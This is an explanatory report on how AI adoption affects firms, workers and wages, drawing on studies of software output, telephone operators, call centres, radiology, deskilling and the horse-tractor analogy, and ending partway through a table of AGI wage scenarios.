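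Most managers report even less effect from AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that American firms that used AI across more of their business performed better, though this too could be because better firms use more AI. These figures come from the early years of AI adoption, when the tools were weaker, so they may understate what current systems can do for a firm.

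Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran a field experiment that avoids the problem of better firms adopting AI first. They held workshops for 515 fast-growing startups and taught a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. According to McAulay's summary, the firms in that group completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others, while their demand for labour was no greater.

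Revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of the firms, so a typical startup did not double its sales. The other startups also used AI, so the experiment measured the benefit of finding better uses for it, which was evidently large for some firms. If this result holds elsewhere, firms will need more than the same technology as their rivals to keep up with them.

### Does writing more code give a firm an edge?

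Software is a favourable test of the claim that firms that use AI will outcompete those that don't, because AI is unusually good at programming and programmers' tools keep detailed records of their work. A common unit in these records is the pull request, a batch of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to a program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also became larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier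 changes did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

AI's contribution to the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same month and estimated that adopting and continuing to use AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time. Some of it may also have come from AI, for instance from automated reviewers, but the data can't show how much.

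The company had to reorganize to handle the extra code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. In April 2026 it was about $19 per pull request, which is still little compared with a developer's pay. But the study did not measure whether the extra code won the company any customers.

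Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work closer to the customer. They combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before AI tools were as widespread. The estimated effects of using all the tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, were much larger for early stages of the work than for finished software:

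| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to stages of the work that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Let A be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, that elasticity gives

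output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26 percent. A firm that used AI only to write code would quickly reach the limit of its advantage, though that limit would rise if AI also took over the reviewing.

The extra releases don't seem to have attracted more users either. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new applications rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any. The new programs may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, a developer who releases 30 percent more software can't expect 30 percent more users. The study leaves out most software that companies make for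 their own use, which doesn't have to attract an audience.

### What weakens the pressure

Many firms survive despite being much less productive than their rivals. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG) (2026)* cites the economist Chad Syverson's finding that, within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a producer at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Less productive firms close more often, but evidently a firm can survive for some time with about half the productivity of a strong rival. It may be the only supplier nearby, or make something that its customers can't easily get elsewhere. If a gap that large does not quickly drive firms out, the 4 percent gain that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for AI is unlikely to do so alone.

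Automation can also give firms market power. In France, 13 percent of the firms in the top 1 percent by sales bought robots, while hardly any of the smallest firms did. If the largest firms gain market share by automating, they may later face less pressure to keep improving, while their smaller rivals face more.

Reorganizing often costs more than the technology. The software company that He and colleagues studied let its engineers use AI tools without limit, yet it took ten months to reach its target. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, similarly found that firms tend to build their AI use on digital systems they already have. A firm without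 such systems has to pay for them too. Under the scrapping rule, it can sensibly keep its existing methods while prices remain high enough.

New firms do not have old methods to replace. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that American startups built around AI were 25 percent smaller than other startups of the same age in the same industry, and that managers and entry-level workers made up a smaller share of their staff. Smaller teams do not prove that these startups produce more cheaply, but the startups may put more pressure on established companies than those companies put on one another.

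Rivals can also copy an adopter before it gains much business. Suppose the other eight firms in the ten-firm example buy the same robots. Every firm can now make about 13.6 units per worker, and none has an advantage. If total sales stay at 10,200 units, the industry needs only about 750 workers, compared with 940 when two firms had robots. Prices would probably fall further and raise sales, but sales would have to reach about 13,600 units to support the original 1,000 jobs. If firms copy to avoid losing customers, competition can spread automation through a whole industry without any firm closing.

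AI tools make this kind of copying fairly easy, since competing firms can subscribe to the same tools. That could explain why *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms (2026)* found that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* likewise reports that public companies showing more signs of AI adoption did not have better operating margins. Both results fit the idea that competition passed the savings on to customers, but they also fit the possibility that AI had not yet saved these companies much.

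## What happens to people when a machine takes over their task?

When every firm in an industry automates, its workers may move to other tasks, find other jobs or stop working. The outcome depends on both the machine and the demand for labour in the rest of the economy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model that much of the research on this question now uses.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

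Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a collection of tasks divided between people and capital. Automation lowers the demand for labour by moving tasks from people to machines (displacement). It also raises the demand for labour by increasing productivity, because cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend on other things, some of which people still make. Separately, new tasks appear for which employers hire people (reinstatement).

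Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 70 of them, so workers receive 70 percent of all spending. Machines then take over seven of the workers' tasks at half the old cost. Workers' share drops to 63 percent, a fall of one tenth. The seven tasks made up 7 percent of spending, so halving their cost lowers the average price of output by about 5 percent (0.5^0.07 ≈ 0.953). Demand for labour, measured by what total wages can buy, falls by about 5.5 percent (0.9 / 0.953 ≈ 0.945), even though the economy has become more productive.

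In this example, workers as a whole would break even only if the machines did the seven tasks at about 22 percent of the old cost. The worst machine for workers is therefore one that is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces as many people as a much cheaper machine would but saves very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

Now suppose seven new tasks for people replace seven that machines did. Workers' share returns to 70 percent and they keep the benefit of the lower prices, so total wages buy about 5 percent more than at the start. A large enough gain in productivity can make up for displacement, but in this model each automated task still reduces labour's share of income, and new tasks restore it. In the long run, the outcome for workers depends mostly on whether new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. It also depends on people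 having a comparative advantage in the new tasks, meaning that people give up less other output by doing them than machines would. Models in which machines do every task, including the new ones, reach very different conclusions.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how displacement by machines and the creation of new tasks affected the demand for labour in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered demand by nearly 0.5 percent a year, and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. Over the next thirty years, displacement rose to about 0.7 percent a year, while new tasks contributed only about 0.35 percent. Productivity also grew more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from falls in the share of an industry's income that went to workers, and the effect of new tasks from rises in that share. Anything else that changes the share, such as growing market power,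 could distort the estimates.

### Where new work comes from

David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller looked for new tasks more directly in *New Frontiers* (2024). Every decade, the US Census Bureau updates its index of the job titles that people write on their census forms. The researchers compared editions to see when titles such as wind turbine technician, sommelier and cybersecurity analyst first appeared. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

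"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" compares the text of patents with descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that extend what workers produce from inventions that do workers' tasks for them. New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many inventions of the first kind. Inventions that automated tasks did not have this effect, so automation does not seem to generate new work to replace what it removes. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services.

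It is easy to read too much into the 60 percent figure, because some new titles are specialized versions of old jobs and the figure doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Finding that out requires following individuals, which is why the history of American telephone operators is so useful.

### The telephone operators

At a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines what happened when AT&T replaced this work with dial telephones and mechanical switches. In 1920, AT&T employed more people than any other American company. Its operators were mostly young, white, American-born women, and about 4 percent of working women in that group were operators. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanized more than half of the US telephone network.

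AT&T seems to have replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches mainly because of the rising cost of connecting calls by hand, not pressure from rivals. In most cities the local AT&T company was the only telephone service. Every new subscriber had to be able to reach all the others, so as a city's network grew, each call passed through more operators and cost more to connect. AT&T's engineers began recommending mechanical switches for large cities in 1917, and the company finished converting its network in 1978.

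The slow rollout produced something close to an experiment. An exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the changeover took only a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changeovers from company records and thousands of newspaper articles. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 changed over by 1940. They compared young women in each of these cities before and after the change with young women in cities that had not changed. The comparison adjusts for population because larger cities tended to go first. Some of the remaining variation in timing was close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

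After a changeover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. That removed about 2 percent of all jobs for women in this age group, but many more lost a possible first job because operators turned over quickly. AT&T's internal memos describe turnover of up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators would hire about 400 women over ten years.

Even so, employment did not fall among the young women who came of age after the change. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants. Wage records from the period are sparse, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence in them that pay fell significantly. Their earlier summary, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (2021), reports that working women aged 19 to 22 had jobs that paid about as well as before, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paying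 ones.

The reason these other jobs appeared is less obvious. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence of reinstatement, in which employers find new uses for workers who have become easier to hire. Mechanical switching did not raise productivity enough to create the jobs, and young white women did not simply push other groups out of office work. But displacement seems to have outweighed the new demand for workers in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak.

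The women who were already operators did worse. Tracing them was difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch. They linked about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators by then, a reduction of about a third. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

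Operators over 25 suffered most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working, and this drop accounts for more than half of the operator jobs their age group lost. Many of the younger women would have left the switchboard within a few years anyway, but the older ones had often made a career of it. These losses do not show up in the employment rate of young women.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

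Early evidence on AI suggests almost the opposite pattern, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and young people finding it harder to get one. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much a language model could speed up or do the tasks in each occupation.

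Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed about 19 percent fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample.

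Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers already in these jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from courses and textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice, which would make beginners less useful to employers without making experienced staff less useful.

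Whether AI caused the shortfall is in dispute, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own results early indicators, not causal estimates. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet pointed to American interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates do not explain well why the decline was so concentrated among beginners. In the August 2026 version of their main paper, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate. Lambert and Schindler found that the spread of remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data.

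Differences in education are harder to rule out. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a second sample of firms, the adjusted gap is 6 points, which could be due to chance. But this adjustment may go too far, because if AI is best at what degree courses teach, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

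Another objection is that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, as Morgan Frank and co-authors found. The payroll records partly support this, since exposed jobs boomed relative to others during the pandemic and then fell back. But by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they had already returned to roughly their position in 2018 and 2019. They kept falling for more than three years afterwards, so the later decline was not just a return to normal.

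The shortfall may also be this large only among ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13 percentage points in ADP's records. It was only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true gap there could be zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was more than 20 points in both. It therefore seems likely that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed office jobs. AI could account for anywhere from a modest share of this difficulty to most of it.

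### Employers in Denmark

A more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with similar employers that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They chose eleven occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, accountants, journalists and customer support staff.

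Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to workers' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects of more than 2 percent in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. But about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the technology, rising to 17 percent where the employer promoted its use. These tasks included checking AI's output and writing rules for how colleagues should use it. 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. This looks like reinstatement within a job, which employment statistics don't record.

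Employment fell among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, much as it did among young Americans. But it fell no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, which is probably the best evidence against blaming AI. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an employer that expects AI to improve may stop hiring beginners before adopting any AI itself. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and since then AI systems have become able to complete much longer tasks without help.

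### Call centres

Customer support is one of the few occupations where total employment has clearly begun to fall. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the world's call centres employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight had a lower headcount than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

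In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to trade association figures cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, likewise reported in May that overseas call centres were still growing.

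These figures can all be roughly right. The Philippine total covers only 2025 and includes back-office work as well as telephone support. A company cutting costs can also automate some calls and move others to a cheaper country, so the Philippines could gain workers while the number worldwide falls. Punongbayan points out that AI may have displaced workers even in a growing industry, because hiring might have been stronger without it. Likewise, AI may not be the only cause of the worldwide decline.

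The effect of AI on the work is better established. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in 2025 that an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. At that rate, a call centre needs 13 percent fewer people to resolve the same number of problems. It would need as many people as before if cheaper service brought in 15 percent more problems. The tool can therefore reduce the number of beginners an employer needs, even though it helps beginners most.

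Like the telephone operators, people who leave call centres often end up in worse-paid work. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries only 10.8 percent of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Reading scans and being a radiologist

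In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that software would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

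A task is usually only part of a job. Mousa cites a study of three Canadian hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, teaching and carrying out procedures.

Software has taken over much of the image reading in some settings. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial with about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which software scored each mammogram for risk and sent only the riskiest to a second radiologist. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. With the software, radiologists caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with the software,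 but the difference could be due to chance. Earlier interim results showed that the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

If reading images takes up 36 percent of a radiologist's time, cutting that reading by 44 percent frees about 16 percent of the radiologist's total time. A department with a long waiting list would use that time to scan more patients. One with no waiting list could manage with fewer radiologists, or hire fewer replacements when people retire.

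So far, demand for scans has grown quickly enough to offset the work that software saves, and a radiologist in the Swedish trial still read every mammogram. Both could change. If hospitals could act on a scan that no doctor had read, and software could also handle most consultations, radiologists would be much less protected by the fact that their job involves more than reading scans. Their experience since 2016 shows that a forecast about a task can come partly true even if the matching forecast about jobs doesn't come true at all.

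### When people stop practising

Someone who keeps a job may still lose the ability that a machine has taken over. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, doctors used the software for some patients and not for others, so the researchers could see how well the doctors performed without it.

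In the three months before doctors began using software that helps detect adenomas, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopy patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. Budzyń and his co-authors suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less attentive without it.

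However, other things also changed between the two periods the study compares. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. In that period, doctors who had the software found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Such software usually raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The result is weak evidence for how much skill doctors lose, but it is a good reason to run a randomized trial.

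Airline pilots have long flown with automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and steer by hand well, even though they seldom used these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

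In schools, pocket calculators mostly did not do the damage to mental arithmetic that people had feared. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, when children are about nine or ten and still learning the basic methods. Regular calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back in that grade.

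AI may have a similar effect on people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students and gave some of them a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without chatbots. Another group, whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

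Taken with the pilots, these studies suggest that machines harm skills people are still learning more than skills they already have. If so, the fall in hiring of young workers may matter more for human ability than anything that happens to experienced workers. Punongbayan worries in The Straits Times that if machines take over the simple calls on which call-centre recruits used to learn, firms will still want experienced staff but will produce fewer of them. He recommends paid apprenticeships, but a firm that funds them risks losing the people it trains to rivals.

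## Could human workers go the way of working horses?

People who lose a task to a machine have mostly found other work, even if it often pays less, but working horses eventually did not. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, counted almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87 percent. The decline accelerated, with numbers falling by 44 percent in the twenty years to 1940, by 46 percent in the next ten and by 57 percent in the eight after that.

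Some accounts put the peak in 1915, at about 21 million. They count farm horses but not mules, whose numbers were still rising, so their series differs from Csorba's. Neither series includes horses that worked off farms, mostly in towns. Those horses numbered about 3.5 million in 1910 and, by one estimate, fewer than 400,000 in 1925.

### Why machines first made more work for horses

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology created more work for horses. Canals reduced the number of horses needed to move a given load, since a horse can tow about fifty times as much by boat as it can pull in a cart, but cheaper transport brought far more cargo. Railways threatened horses more directly. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did three years after the railway opened. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations,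 and the number of horses working in English transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

On American farms, horses pulled ploughs, planters, mowers and reapers. According to the economic historian William White, the average farm had three or four horses or mules in 1910. Steam engines had been available for decades, but self-propelled ones weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet ground and sometimes exploded. Farmers used them mainly for threshing and ploughing dry soil.

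Anyone who predicted in 1830 that engines would soon replace horses was wrong for the rest of the century, because each machine took over some of the horses' work and increased the demand for the work that remained.

### How the tractor caught up

The first petrol tractors had the same limitation. They were good at ploughing, which White estimates took 60 percent of the power needed in a year to grow wheat. Farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing, and a tractor could replace those but not the others, because it was too heavy and too low to drive between rows of growing corn or cotton to clear the weeds.

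International Harvester's Farmall, which went on general sale in 1925, could cultivate row crops. Rubber tyres followed in 1932, and a small model suited to farms with a single horse or mule came out in 1934. Even so, about four-fifths of farms with tractors in 1940 still kept horses or mules.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers switched from horses to tractors as fast as was profitable, though many economists have thought they were too slow. In their model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour each year, unhindered by ignorance or a shortage of credit. Given the actual prices and wages, the model reproduces the spread of tractors from 1910 to 1960 quite closely.

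Tractors spread slowly at first for two reasons. They more than doubled in quality between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer who waited got a much better machine. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. Horses required more human labour than tractors, so higher wages made them more expensive to use. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model underestimated the number of tractors in the late 1950s by about 30 percent.

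Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode give more weight to the horse market. Tractors reduced demand for horses and feed. This made both cheaper, which helped horses compete. By 1925 a mature horse sold for less than half its 1915 price in real terms. Manuelli and Seshadri reply that holding horse prices at their 1910 level barely changes their results, because buying the animal is a small part of the cost of using it. That seems right about horse prices, but cheaper feed may have mattered more.

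Wages also complicate the comparison with people. Machines replaced horses partly because the people who drove and fed the horses became more expensive to employ. The adoption of a machine that needs no human operator would not depend on rising wages in this way.

### When a horse no longer earns its keep

Under the scrapping rule, a farmer keeps a horse as long as its work is worth more than its upkeep. Suppose feed costs $0.50 a day and stabling and care cost $0.30, while a tractor does the same work for $1.00. The farmer keeps the horse. Some years later, better tractors do the work for $0.60, and feed has fallen to $0.35 because there are fewer horses to eat it. The horse now costs $0.65 a day, so the farmer is better off without it. The horse is as strong as ever, but the value of its work has fallen by $0.40 a day and its upkeep by only $0.15.

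The figures fit this pattern. Hay prices fell by about half between 1910 and 1930, but looking after horses still took the farmer's time. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs. Growing feed also used valuable land. According to White, horses and mules ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow.

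Horse numbers fell mainly because breeders raised too few foals to replace the animals that died. Around 1930 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only about half the foals needed to maintain the stock. By Csorba's figures, the number of horses slaughtered for animal food was equal to only 6 percent of the decline in 1940, though it reached 49 percent in 1956. Many of the remaining animals did very little work. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

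### Leontief's comparison and its limits

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, expected machines to reduce the role of human labour as tractors had reduced the role of horses. By the same reasoning, accepting lower pay would only delay the process, as cheaper feed had done for the horse. Leontief first drew the comparison in 1966 and returned to it in the early 1980s, when American unemployment was above 10 percent and each recession seemed to leave more people out of work than the last.

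Unemployment then fell, and apart from the first months of the pandemic in 2020 it has stayed below its 1982 peak. This is evidence against Leontief's timing, but weaker evidence against comparing workers to horses, because people also wrongly predicted the horse's replacement for a long time before it happened.

A better objection is that human workers have no exact equivalent of a horse's keep. An employer compares what a worker produces with the worker's wage, and the wage can fall as long as somebody will accept it. If there is a legal minimum wage, a job disappears once the work is worth less than that. Otherwise, the wage can fall to the least the worker can live on, which depends on their other income. Someone with a good pension can work for nothing, but someone with no savings, relatives or benefits to rely on cannot work for long at a wage that doesn't cover food and rent.

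People also learn new tasks, and the tractor is good evidence of how much this matters. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, estimate that the mechanization of American farming moved more than eight million workers into other jobs, and that the American economy of 1954 was 8 percent larger than it would have been with the farm technology of 1910. The tractor, which replaced working horses, therefore made people richer on average. The adjustment was slow, and for years farm wages were well below what similar workers earned elsewhere.

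Unlike horses, people can own property, so a worker could own the machine that does their old job and live on the income from it. People can also vote for taxes and benefits. And they are the customers for whom the economy produces things. Being customers gives them limited protection, because businesses respond to spending, and people without wages can spend only if they have money from another source.

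In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the comparison skips several steps. Besides being able to do what horses did, tractors had to become close enough substitutes, at a low enough price, in nearly everything horses were used for. Albrecht thinks the equivalent claim about AI and people skips even more steps. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, makes a related case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task a person can. Tabarrok argues that people and AI systems are far from perfect substitutes, so people can specialize and trade with them, and that people will control the wealth AI creates.

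### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even a person who is worse than a machine at everything has a comparative advantage in some task, and so always has something to offer by specializing and trading. But we can infer little about the person's pay from this.

Suppose a machine costs $5 an hour and cooks 50 meals an hour, so cooking a meal costs $0.10. A person cooks 4 meals an hour. If the meals are equally good, nobody will pay the person more than $0.10 a meal, so the person can earn at most $0.40 an hour.

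The machine and the person could also do a second task, laundry. In an hour, the machine can wash 100 loads, at $0.05 a load, and the person can wash 2. Cooking a meal takes the machine as long as washing two loads, but takes the person only as long as washing half a load. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, despite being far slower at it. An hour of cooking by the person frees the machine for nearly five minutes, enough to wash 8 loads worth $0.40 in total, so the machine's owner gains by hiring the person at any wage below $0.40 an hour. The person can earn up to four times as much from cooking as from laundry, but that is still at most $0.40 an hour.

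*On comparative advantage and AGI* also concludes that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. In *What about the horses*, Tabarrok reports that critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett accept that human labour will keep some value but think it could be worth less than the cost of staying alive.

Whether $0.40 an hour is enough to live on depends on what else has become cheap. An hour's wage pays for the cooking of four meals, as many as the person could have cooked at home in that time. But the person also needs ingredients and somewhere to live, and both require land. If the price of cooking collapses but the price of land does not, the wage will not cover them. The wage would be higher if machines were scarce. If demand pushed the rent of a machine up to $500 an hour, a machine-cooked meal would cost $10,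 and the person could earn $40 an hour.

### Wages when machines can do every task

Several economists have modelled what would happen to wages as machines come close to being able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do more demanding tasks every year, and are as productive as people at any task they can do. The economy needs a balance of tasks, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing enough of another.

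As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation pushes wages in both directions, because it raises output but crowds workers into the tasks that are left. Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, workers stop being scarcer than machines once machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 percent. From then on, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, returning to their level before any automation by the time machines can do 91 percent. Output per worker is by then eleven times higher. On these assumptions, we can infer little from a long period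 of rising wages about what will happen once few tasks are left for workers.

In practice, people also save and build more machines, which makes workers scarcer again. Korinek and Suh simulated this race between automation and investment in four scenarios. The dates in the two AGI scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages | Labour's share of income |
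|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks pass to machines each year, and some always remain | Rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2 percent a year | Starts at 66 percent and falls slightly |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Tends to zero |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Tends to zero |
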